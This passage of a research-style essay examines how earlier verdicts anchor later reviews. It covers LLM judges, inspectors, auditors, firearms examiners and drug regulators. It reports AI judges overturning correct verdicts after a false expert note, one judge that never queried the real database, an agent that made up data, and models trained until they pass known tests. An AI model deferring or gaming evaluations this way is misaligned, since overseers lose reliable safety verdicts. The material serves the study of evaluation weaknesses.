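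That assumes the reviewers find the second piece of evidence. In all of these experiments the researchers chose the material, and everyone in a given trial judged the same slides, images or papers. Safety teams decide which tests to run, which transcripts to read and when to stop. A team that expects to confirm a low risk may search less thoroughly, and could then reach the wrong verdict even if it correctly weighs everything it finds. None of the trials measured this, so they may underestimate how much an earlier verdict affects a real investigation.

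The experts in these studies saw a diagnosis, a number or one line on a checklist, without the reasoning behind it, whereas a developer's risk report sets out its argument at length. An outside reviewer can check each step and may find the weak one, but a long, competent argument may also be more persuasive than a bare label. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that a first report sometimes contains critical information that the second doctor needs. An earlier report on an AI model is even more likely to contain such information, because the earlier team may have had access to training data or internal experiments that nobody else has seen.

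The experts in these trials worked alone and mostly anonymously, but safety reviewers discuss their findings and sign their names. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out these social pressures, and suggest that reviewers who know that others are watching may defend their first position harder. They also cite a large randomised trial at ICML that tested for herding in reviewers' discussions and found no evidence of it, so discussion doesn't necessarily make people conform.

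The object under review stayed the same in nearly all of these studies. The pathologists looked at the same slides a year later, so the earlier diagnosis still referred to the tissue they were examining. In Liu's trial the figure did change, but the experimenter told the reviewers exactly what was new. An AI model, by contrast, may have gone through months of further training between two reviews, and nobody can give its reviewers a complete list of what that training changed.

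## Experiments in which AI judges saw an earlier score

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale.

An AI judge normally keeps no memory between requests, so an earlier verdict can influence it only if that verdict is in the text it receives. Earlier verdicts easily end up there. Software that sends an answer back for improvement until it passes may keep the old scores in the record, and a cheap classifier may pass its label to a better one. Some methods supply earlier scores on purpose. The procedure in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) gives a judge its previous verdict with an analysis of possible biases and asks it to decide again. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes adding a different answer's score to the judge's input to make its scoring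 more consistent.

The lack of memory also makes AI judges convenient to study. Researchers can give a judge the same text thousands of times, with and without an earlier verdict, whereas the pathologists had to wait at least a year before they read the same slides again.

### Failing scores on a revised text

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. Another model had written them to be competent but not exceptional, and the texts stayed the same throughout the experiment.

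In some runs, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In others, it also saw a note that the text was a revision. In the rest, the note also gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99 so that it was always a fail. They repeated everything 100 times at each of four settings for the randomness of the model's output. This came to 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

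The table compares the runs that included a failing score with the runs that had no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
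| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. Neither of the two increases in the pass rate was statistically significant. The size of Claude's drop is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 1.14) because it varied a lot between texts. Gemma's scores barely changed, yet it passed noticeably fewer texts, which can happen when many scores are close to the pass mark.

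It is less clear that the judges were anchoring on the number itself. In a follow-up, Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a piece of creative writing on which GPT-4.1 had shown a strong effect. The average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the note about a revision and 4.36 with an earlier failing score. Whether that failing score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference, although in ordinary anchoring a lower number should pull the answer further down. That did happen on one of the summaries, where each extra point in the earlier score added about 0.27 points to the new one. So GPT-4.1 may sometimes respond to being told of a failure rather than to the specific score, much as the novice peer reviewers responded to being told of a rejection.

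The random scores deserved no weight, but nobody told the judges they were random. A judge that treated an earlier fail as real had some reason to mark the text down, though not much, because the fail was for a previous draft and the judge had the whole new draft to read. The experiment therefore shows that the new scores were not independent of the old ones, but it can't show exactly how much of the shift was unreasonable.

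Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities with simple estimation questions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes AnchorBench, a set of tests by Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues (2026) that distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and puts them in different parts of the prompt. Jhang's own test presents the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. A sensible model should ignore the number when it is presented as random, and might also ignore it when the source is reliable if the model already knows the answer.

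*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that an anchor's effect depended on what the model already knew. On general-knowledge questions, the open model gpt-oss-120B typically ignored the anchor and gave its usual answer. On questions about invented quantities it more or less copied the anchor, which may have been rational, because it had no other information. Most safety judgments fall between these cases, because there is real evidence but it isn't conclusive. Results also depend on the details of the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with anchoring in nine models, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis.

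### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 cases with known answers, taken from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and the system's original classifier, a small Llama model, had got only about half of them right.

The classifier was wrong on 222 cases. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these when it saw no earlier label, but only 25 when it saw the classifier's wrong label, which is 48% fewer. On the other 219 cases, where the classifier was right, the researchers attached a false label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those 167, or 10%.

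The earlier label was always wrong in these tests, so it could not help. In the real system, about half of the labels would have been right.

For AI safety, the most important question is whether a judge becomes too lenient after an earlier verdict of "safe". The random scores can't be used to answer this, because all of them were fails. The false labels are slightly more relevant. None of the 219 cases that received them was compliant, so "compliant" was always one of the two false labels available, and the researchers presumably attached it to about half of the cases. But they don't report the results for those cases separately.

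None of this material was evidence about the safety of an AI model, and the judges are no longer the newest models. The effect also averaged only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. This might suggest that an earlier score matters less when the judge has something technical to check.

### Judges that could check the evidence themselves

A more recent experiment gives little support to that hope. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open models as judges of work by AI agents, such as moving records between databases, sorting files and fixing bugs. The judges saw the full record of each agent's actions and could investigate with tools, for example by running code or querying the finished database. Automatic checks determined the right answers.

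Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. It overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts across all tasks.

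Some of these changes may be noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges that saw no history agreed with their own earlier verdicts only 86% of the time at a common randomness setting. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

The judges' written reasoning is better evidence that the sentence mattered. In one case an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 were there whether or not it was shown the expert's supposed verdict. It passed the work with 99% confidence when it hadn't seen the verdict, but failed it when it had, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Brown and colleagues had a panel of three AI models classify the overturned verdicts. By the panel's classification, in about 70% of those from the two Claude judges, the judge had likewise found the right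 answer and then overruled itself.

In other cases the judge stopped looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up its own tables with 12 rows. A judge that saw no earlier verdict used its tools 30 times, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When the judge read that an expert had found all the requirements met, it used its tools 11 times and never queried the real tables. It noticed that the data looked like a sample, but called this a minor concern and rated the work 95% complete. The experiments on human experts could not measure this kind of failure. This case is only one example, and the Claude judges mostly made the other kind of mistake, but it is the closest these experiments come to a safety reviewer who reads "low risk" and doesn't run the decisive test.

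The Claude judges were slightly more likely to give up a correct verdict in runs where they had taken more investigative steps, while the open models were less likely to. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling judges like the Claude models to look harder won't fix the problem. This is plausible, but the correlations are weak (about 0.2), and a judge whose evidence contradicts an expert may take more steps because of the conflict.

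*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) also suggests that first impressions can matter more when models gather their own evidence. The order of two documents on the first page of results influenced nine of ten models when they searched for information themselves, but order detectably affected only one when they received all the documents in full at the start. The models had different amounts of evidence in the two set-ups, so the comparison is only rough.

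Brown and colleagues tested false verdicts in both directions. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false "failed" overturned more correct verdicts than a false "passed". The pathologists and grant reviewers also seemed easier to move towards the harsher view. A false "passed" overturned more correct verdicts only on the bug-fixing tasks. Brown and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the agents had already produced passing tests, which made the false verdict easier to believe. The file on an AI model usually contains many tests that it passed, so safety reviewers are often in a similar position.

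### Which earlier verdicts had the most influence

Brown and colleagues then varied the wording, using Sonnet 4.6 and a task in which the judge marked which types of error a piece of work contained. A sentence stating that the errors were present had far more influence than one asking the judge to check for them. Confident wording had more influence than hesitant wording, and claims attributed to a domain expert had more than those attributed to a previous AI judge, although claims from every source had a substantial effect. Naming a reviewer without giving a conclusion had about the same effect as adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

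An earlier verdict can sway an AI judge even when it doesn't look authoritative. On the pass-or-fail task, a remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

The supposed expert's verdict also had about half as much effect when it appeared in the middle of the agent's record as when it appeared in the judge's instructions. This may help explain an older result in *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which added fake authoritative sources to answers that 11 AI judges were comparing for safety. None of the judges clearly favoured those answers, and several marked them down. An AI judge may be more sceptical of claims in the material under review than of claims in its instructions, where a developer would normally put the results of an earlier review.

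### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions on one summary with GPT-4.1. One told the model to ignore the earlier verdict, and the other told it to reason through each criterion before giving a score. Neither reduced the effect of the failing scores.

| Instruction | Score with no history | Score with an earlier fail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
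| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Ignore earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the average above the pass mark, but it raised scores given without a history slightly more. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, so a 1.0 and a 3.9 had the same effect, but the presence of a failing score still lowered the result.

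The warning worked better on the messages. GPT-4.1 switched from a correct verdict to the false label in 7 of 163 cases (4%), compared with 17 of 167 (10%) without the warning, and its overall accuracy no longer fell. When it reasoned step by step, it switched in 20 of 149 cases (13%). *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) likewise found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Having the models first restate every number in the question seemed to help slightly, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

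Brown and colleagues got a larger benefit from a one-line warning. False notes overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts without the warning and 5% with it. But the warning also made the judge reject more correct notes. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge gave on its own, so it was right whenever that verdict was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 accepted 30% of these corrections without the warning and 12% with it.

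These figures imply that the warning improves accuracy only if the judge alone would be right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the note. A good judge would easily exceed that rate if the earlier reviewer was careless, but a judge might not if the note came from a competent safety team. However, only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so the warning removed less good judgment than it appears to have. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, and they expect a more general warning to do worse.

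### Judges that barely respond to a new standard

AI judges can also fail to change their verdicts when they should. Alloula and colleagues asked 13 judges to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe, and then changed the definition of "unsafe". One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. In one set of requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but changed about 5%.

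The judges seem to have understood the definitions. When the researchers presented the same rules as a way of sorting requests into "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the judges changed more than twice as many answers. Most judges could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the judges were relying on the idea of safety they had learned in training.

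In a reassessment, this could look like anchoring, although it isn't, because the judges saw no earlier verdict. Suppose a developer adopts a stricter definition of dangerous behaviour after an incident and has the same AI judge score the old transcripts again. Most verdicts would stay the same, and the developer might take this as confirmation that the old ones were right.

One sentence from a supposed expert sways AI judges more than a whole new definition does. This may be because the expert's sentence is a claim about the case, while a definition is an instruction. Brown and colleagues also found that claims had more influence than instructions. Alloula and colleagues found that judges did use new facts, and became somewhat more accurate when given explanations of slang that was too recent for their training. But this explanation for the difference is only a guess, because the two experiments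 used different tasks and mostly different models.

### The same judge again, or a new one

None of these experiments compared a judge's response to its own earlier verdict with its response to someone else's. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* shows judges their own verdicts, but it adds the analysis of possible biases at the same time, so the verdict's influence is hard to isolate. It is therefore still unclear whether AI judges defend their own verdicts, as the grant reviewers often did.

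A developer could avoid that question by using a newer judge and leaving the old scores out of its input, but then the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a judge can change both how answers rank and how harshly they are scored, and that newer judges are not predictably harsher or more lenient. It recommends trying a new judge on a fixed set of familiar cases before using it to score anything important. If only the harshness has changed, the developer can adjust the scores. If the ranking has changed, the developer needs to score the old material again, and if the new judge can't tell good cases from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use its scores.

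## Repeat inspections and audits by the same and by new reviewers

Health departments inspect the same restaurants and accounting firms audit the same clients year after year, sometimes sending the previous reviewer and sometimes a new one. Researchers can use the records to compare the two kinds of visit. This is a natural experiment, in which ordinary staffing changes create something like the two groups of a planned trial.

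Inspectors choose where to look, and what they inspect can change between visits. AI safety reviews share both features, which the experiments on pathologists and peer reviewers mostly lacked. But researchers don't control who inspects what, so comparing returning inspectors with new ones can easily mislead.

Suppose a returning inspector reports 10 violations and a new one would have reported 12. The returning inspector may have relied too much on their last report. But the new inspector may be stricter, or the agency may have sent someone new because a customer complained. The new inspector may also know less and write up something the old one had already checked and found harmless, so a longer list of violations doesn't always mean a better inspection.

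An unusually bad inspection result is partly bad luck, so the next result will tend to be better whoever does the inspection. If agencies usually send the same inspector back to the worst places, returning inspectors will look lenient even if they aren't.

### Restaurants and factories

In *A Tale of Repetition*, a study of restaurant inspections in Florida, Jin and Lee (2018) found that inspectors differed in how strict they were and in which violations they cared about. After accounting for these differences, they found that a new inspector still reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit. Jin and Lee think this is probably because inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a place.

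Paying less attention on a return visit can be sensible. If cold stores rarely get worse in three months, an inspector who found one in good order in March has good reason to spend June's limited time on the kitchen. This is anchoring only if the inspector skips the cold store more often than its record justifies, and a count of violations can't show whether that happened. Still, an earlier verdict can affect which evidence an inspector collects, as it seems to have done with the AI judge that never queried the real database.

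Factory audits show a similar pattern. Many brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before.

Short and colleagues also found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations, so a company may gain nothing by replacing a veteran who knows the factory with a novice who doesn't. All-male teams and auditors paid by the supplier instead of the buyer also reported fewer violations. The finding about payment is relevant to AI because the developer employs most of the people who reassess its models, although it has nothing to do with earlier verdicts.

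Neither study can fully rule out that the inspected sites improved between visits. A factory on its third audit has already received two lists of faults to fix, so its auditors should find fewer. Researchers can adjust for some of this, but a measure of quality that doesn't come from the inspector would be better.

### Medical-device plants and later recalls

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used product recalls to study plants that make medical devices for the American market. It combined 4,767 inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2000 and 2006 with 2,863 recalls. Ball explained the choice of recalls in *UI study*, a trade-press report in Cutting Tool Engineering, saying that a drop in violations might reflect better conditions, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate.

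Ball and colleagues estimated the hazard of a recall, which is roughly the chance that a plant will have a recall within a short period. Compared with the hazard after an inspector's first visit to a plant, it was 21% higher after the same inspector's second visit and 57% higher after the third. The 21% figure is more reliable, because the study's online appendix lists 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

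Inspection results also became less informative. An FDA inspection in this period could end in official action, voluntary action by the company or no action. Plants with better results generally had fewer recalls afterwards. But the estimates in the appendix imply that each further visit by the same inspector raised the recall hazard by about 20% when the result was official action, and by about 40% when it was no action. By the third visit, the recall hazard after a result of no action was barely lower than after official action.

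The FDA doesn't seem to have kept sending the same people to troubled plants, which could otherwise have explained the rise in hazard with repeat visits. Ball and colleagues found that neither a plant's recent recalls nor the result of its previous inspection predicted how often its inspector had been there before. Inspectors tended to have more experience of plants whose devices needed the strictest kind of approval, but the main analysis allowed for that. The hazard also rose when the researchers compared each inspector's visits only with that inspector's other visits, which rules out differences in strictness between inspectors. It rose in both routine and compliance inspections, so follow-up visits to bad plants don't explain it either.

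It is harder to say what went wrong at these plants. Siemsen suggested to Cutting Tool Engineering that managers grow familiar with an inspector and relax their standards. In that case, the plant changed first and the inspector failed to notice. Inspectors did not become measurably more lenient, since their number of earlier visits made no clear difference to the odds of official action, although the estimate is also consistent with odds about 18% lower or 27% higher with each visit. But if the plants were getting worse, inspectors should have called for official action more often, so an unchanged rate could reflect anchoring, or managers who had learned what this inspector looks at.

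AI developers could learn the same thing about a regular evaluator. A company that knows which tests to expect may adjust its training until the model passes them, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone. The evaluator would then keep seeing good results from tests that had become less informative.

In 73% of return visits, the inspector had also carried out the plant's previous inspection. The recall hazard rose by about 22% with each of these back-to-back visits. But when a different inspector had visited in between, the first inspector's return was associated with a recall hazard about 40% lower.

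An inspector who returns after a colleague's visit still knows the building and the managers. If familiarity itself were harmful, it should have done some harm here too. Perhaps the colleague found faults that the plant then fixed, or wrote a report that gave the returning inspector new things to check. The returning inspector was also no longer reviewing only their own last verdict. The 423 such visits are enough to take the pattern seriously, but the records don't show which explanation is right. Ball and colleagues recommend rotating inspectors and planning the order in which they visit.

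### Rotating the lead partner in a financial audit

A financial audit is closer to an AI safety review than a restaurant inspection is. A team spends weeks checking a long document that the client wrote about itself, and a senior accountant, the engagement partner, takes responsibility for the conclusion. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, as Lennox describes in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, the engagement partner and the partner who reviews their work must each hand over to someone else at least once every five years.

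Mandatory rotation of audit partners makes for a cleaner natural experiment, because it forces a change whether or not the last audit went well. The firm still chooses the successor and may replace a partner early. The successor didn't sign the earlier verdicts but usually knows them, because he or she takes over the firm's files.

Some studies find that auditors correct more errors around a change of partner. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as expected from a fresh look, but also in the departing partner's last year. Departing partners probably take more care because they know a successor will soon go through their work. If so, auditors can find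 faults in accounts they have approved for years when they have enough reason to look.

Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found that American companies discovered and announced more errors in their past accounts after a new audit partner took over. New errors entered the accounts at the same rate as before. This fits the idea that new partners notice mistakes their predecessors accepted, but it isn't evidence that they run better audits in general.

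Two American papers, however, found no significant decline in the quality of companies' financial reporting over an audit partner's five years, and little or no evidence that a new partner improved it, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). One of them found some signs that audits got worse under a new partner, perhaps because the new partner knew less about the client. According to Lennox, the US General Accounting Office concluded in 2003 that requiring companies to change their whole audit firm might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, partly because the old firm's knowledge would be lost.

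These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a new audit partner can discover a three-year-old mistake in the first month and still do a slightly worse job on this year's accounts. The measures are also ambiguous, since more adjustments may mean that auditors caught more errors or that the company's draft contained more.

The second group of studies also doesn't rule out anchoring among auditors, because successors who read the old files may anchor on them from the first day. If old and new partners both stay too close to last year's conclusions, replacing one with the other won't change audit quality, however strong the anchoring is. Rotation can therefore reveal only the anchoring that the new partner doesn't share.

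Firms can also rotate partners without losing everyone who knows the client. *Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* examined audits signed by two partners and compared replacing one partner at a time to replacing both at once. Staggered changes were associated with more audit adjustments, fewer later corrections to published accounts and fewer penalties for the auditors, whether the change was voluntary or compulsory. This suggests that a newcomer does better work alongside someone who knows the client. The study compared only two ways of rotating, so it can't show that rotating is better than keeping both partners.

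### Firearms examiners who did or didn't know the first conclusion

In all of these records, the new reviewer could usually find out what the previous one had concluded. To learn how much that knowledge matters, researchers need to compare new reviewers who know the first verdict with new reviewers who don't. Forensic laboratories provide this comparison.

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and a second examiner often checks the conclusion. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (Mattijssen et al., 2020) compared two versions of this check in real cases. The second examiner knew the first examiner's conclusion in the non-blind version but not in the blind one.

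The two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of the blind checks but only 12.5% of the non-blind ones, according to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services. If the cases were otherwise similar, knowing the first examiner's conclusion prevented about seven in ten disagreements. The difference is far larger than the one between the pathologists' blinded and sequential readings.

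Part of the gap may come from the examiners answering different questions. A blind examiner has to decide how strong the evidence is, while one who knows the first conclusion can instead ask whether it is reasonable, and may accept it even if they would have chosen a slightly stronger or weaker one. That isn't necessarily a mistake, but their signature is then weaker evidence for the conclusion than it appears. METR was in much the same position when it reviewed Anthropic's claims.

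It is also unclear whether the blind checks were more accurate. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe this as the only empirical study of verification in firearms work, and note that nobody knew the true answers in these cases. The blind examiner must have caught errors in some of the extra disagreements, but may have been wrong in others. The pathologists' blinded readings were no more accurate than their sequential ones.

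A 2023 test shows how an error can survive a non-blind check. Firearms examiners had to say whether four bullets came from the same gun as a reference bullet. None of them did, and one was so different that almost everyone got it right. For the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches. One examiner who made this mistake had asked a colleague to verify the result. The colleague knew the examiner's conclusion and agreed without further discussion.

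Mistakes of this kind also occur in real cases. Scurich and Albright describe how three examiners at the Rhode Island crime laboratory in 2024 matched items that could not have come from the same gun. Scientific American reports that an outside expert discovered the error, and that the marks on the two cartridge cases were visibly different, with rounded corners on one and square corners on the other. The article attributes the error partly to non-blind verification. It also mentions an examiner who testified to never having seen a second examiner disagree in more than 50 years. These examples can't show how often non-blind checks fail, but a check that never produces a disagreement can't be catching any errors.

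Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification. They call it worse than ineffective, because courts may believe that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They are right that the second opinion isn't independent. But they acknowledge that it is still unknown whether blind verification would catch more errors, and they call for more research.

### Anchoring, familiarity and reluctance to disagree

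A reviewer can stay close to an earlier verdict because of anchoring, because they have become used to the people they inspect, or because they don't want to contradict themselves or a colleague. The comparisons in these records differ in which of these causes they change.

| Who takes the second look | Knows the earlier verdict? | Knows the people inspected? | Whom a different verdict would contradict |
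|---|---|---|---|
| Same inspector or partner | Yes | Yes | Themselves |
| New inspector or partner | Usually | Usually not | A colleague |
| Second firearms examiner, non-blind | Yes | Does not apply | A colleague |
| Second firearms examiner, blind | No | Does not apply | Nobody, as far as they know |

A new inspector isn't familiar with the place and doesn't have to contradict their own earlier verdict, and either difference could explain the extra violations found in Florida. New inspectors usually still know the earlier verdict, so they may have anchored on it too, only less. The figure of 13 to 18% therefore doesn't measure the full effect of an earlier verdict.

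Familiarity with the subject isn't a problem in the firearms study, because the examiners assess bullets rather than people. But hiding the first conclusion from them removes two influences at the same time, anchoring on that conclusion and awkwardness about contradicting the colleague who reached it.

Rank seems to have mattered. The odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners as for lower-status ones. Scurich and Albright add that knowing the first conclusion had a stronger effect when the first examiner outranked the second, for example by being the only one of the two allowed to testify in court. The explanation may be deference, or it may be that senior examiners are better, in which case their conclusions deserve more weight. But Scurich and Albright say there is no empirical method for telling skilled examiners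 from unskilled ones.

Social pressure can't fully explain why experts move towards an earlier verdict when they see it. The pathologists in the rereading experiment moved towards diagnoses from people they would not have to face, though less than the firearms examiners did. The firearms examiners may have moved further because they worked in the same laboratory as the people they were checking, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

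An experiment could separate the two influences by telling all the second examiners the first conclusion but letting half of them report their own confidentially. If that half disagreed with the first conclusion about as often as examiners who hadn't been told it, the problem would be reluctance to contradict a colleague, and a laboratory could reduce it by keeping second opinions anonymous. If they still agreed nearly 90% of the time, anonymity would not help much, and the laboratory would have to hide the first conclusion.

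Separating familiarity from anchoring would require reviewers who know the inspected party well but don't know its latest result. The device inspectors who returned after a colleague's visit nearly met this requirement. The FDA could have completed the comparison by withholding the colleague's report from some of them until they finished their own inspections.

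## Drug safety reviews after approval

Before a regulator approves a new medicine, companies test it on a limited number of people, often for months rather than years. Millions of people may then take it for much longer. Regulators therefore expect to learn things the first reviewers could not have known, and they sometimes judge a medicine three or four times. They also tend to publish the votes and memos behind a decision, so readers can follow an earlier verdict from one review to the next.

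### How regulators judge an approved medicine again

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring and review of a medicine's safety after approval. It usually starts with reports of suspected harms from doctors, patients and companies. A single report proves little, because a patient with diabetes, for example, might have had a heart attack without the medicine. If the reports form a pattern, regulators look for better evidence in new trials or in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of existing trials. They may also ask a committee of outside experts to vote. Regulators can then take no action, add a warning, restrict who may take the medicine, or remove it from the market.

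Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, went through nearly all of these steps. The FDA approved it in 1999. As Cohen recounts in *Rosiglitazone* (2010), the World Health Organization noticed reports of heart problems in 2004 and alerted the company. GlaxoSmithKline pooled its own trials, found more cardiac events among people on the drug, and reported this to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2006. Warnings, restrictions and a European suspension followed over the next four years.

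AI developers have rough equivalents for most parts of a drug safety review. Incidents take the place of side-effect reports, new evaluations take the place of trials, and extra safeguards or limited access take the place of warnings and restrictions. The main difference is that a drug stays the same between reviews. A rosiglitazone tablet from 2010 contained the same compound as one from 1999, so a trial that began in 2001 could still inform a decision in 2013. An AI model may have changed since its last review, so some of the old evidence may no longer apply to it.

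A drug can still be used in new conditions, though, and combining it with another medicine is a little like putting an AI model in a new scaffold. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) describes what happened when doctors wanted to prescribe rosiglitazone with insulin. The FDA refused to approve the combination in 2001 because of the risk to the heart, and asked for longer trials. It approved the combination in 2003 without those trials, although its reviewers still thought the risk was higher, and advised against it in 2007. The EMA had ruled the combination out from the start, but lifted that ban at the end of 2007, just as the evidence against the combination was growing.

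The two agencies moved in opposite directions and ended up with similar labels. Pouwels and van Grootheest find the European decision hard to understand, and it may well have been a mistake. But attachment to an earlier verdict can't explain it, because both agencies had abandoned theirs.

### Whether the office that approved a drug should judge its harms

The argument over who should do the judging grew out of another drug, rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That November, David Graham, a safety reviewer at the FDA, told the US Senate that the office that approved new drugs also controlled what the agency did about their later harms. Graham's own office, which studied those harms, could only advise.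 His complaint was about people defending their own past work rather than about anchoring, since an office looks bad if a drug it approved turns out to be dangerous.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to examine the whole system. The institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (released in September 2006 and published in 2007), described "fierce disagreements" between the Office of New Drugs and the safety office, according to MM+M. It also contrasted the thorough review of drugs before approval with the relative neglect of those already on sale. Because the committee did not set out to examine how the FDA had handled particular drugs, the report is evidence of a badly designed system but doesn't show whether the reviewers of rofecoxib gave their first verdict too much weight.

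Some members of Congress wanted a separate drug safety office. The committee preferred shared responsibility, according to Applied Clinical Trials. It recommended putting a member of the safety staff on the review team for every new drug and, according to the National Academies' summary, giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. Psychiatric News reported that it also wanted a formal review of what doctors had learned about each drug in its first five years on the market. A fixed date allows a review to start without anyone having to admit to a suspicion first, regardless of who does the reviewing.

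The FDA replied in *The Future of Drug Safety*, promising organisational changes to improve communication between the two staffs, but not joint authority. Citeline's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report* counted 18 changes that the agency said it had recently begun, but judged that several of its answers weren't quite what the institute had in mind. Congress went further in September 2007 with a law that, according to HHS, the US health department, gave the FDA more money and new powers over drug safety. One new power allowed the agency to make a company restrict how doctors prescribe a risky drug. Before that, the FDA's main choices had been to negotiate a stronger warning or seek the drug's removal.

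The complaint continued after the reforms. During the dispute over rosiglitazone, the consumer group Public Citizen published a commentary arguing that the FDA had for too long favoured the Office of New Drugs whenever the two offices disagreed.

In 2012 the European Union created a separate safety committee within the EMA, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, to assess harms from medicines and recommend what to do about them. For medicines that the EMA handles centrally, the committee that recommends approvals still adopts the final opinion, but it must explain any departure from the safety committee's advice. Members of the safety committee didn't approve the drug, so they have less reason to defend the approval. But they know that their colleagues approved it, and usually why, so the arrangement does little to reduce anchoring.

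### Two offices that kept their views

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone was an early test of the American arrangement. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 42 trials. It found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone than without it (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%), according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. In July the FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug raised the risk to the heart, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug class that includes rosiglitazone.

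The two FDA offices then disagreed. The Office of New Drugs saw too little evidence to withdraw the drug and recommended stronger warnings and a new trial, while the safety office wanted it off the market. Janet Woodcock, who directed the centre that included both offices, kept the drug on sale with a prominent warning.

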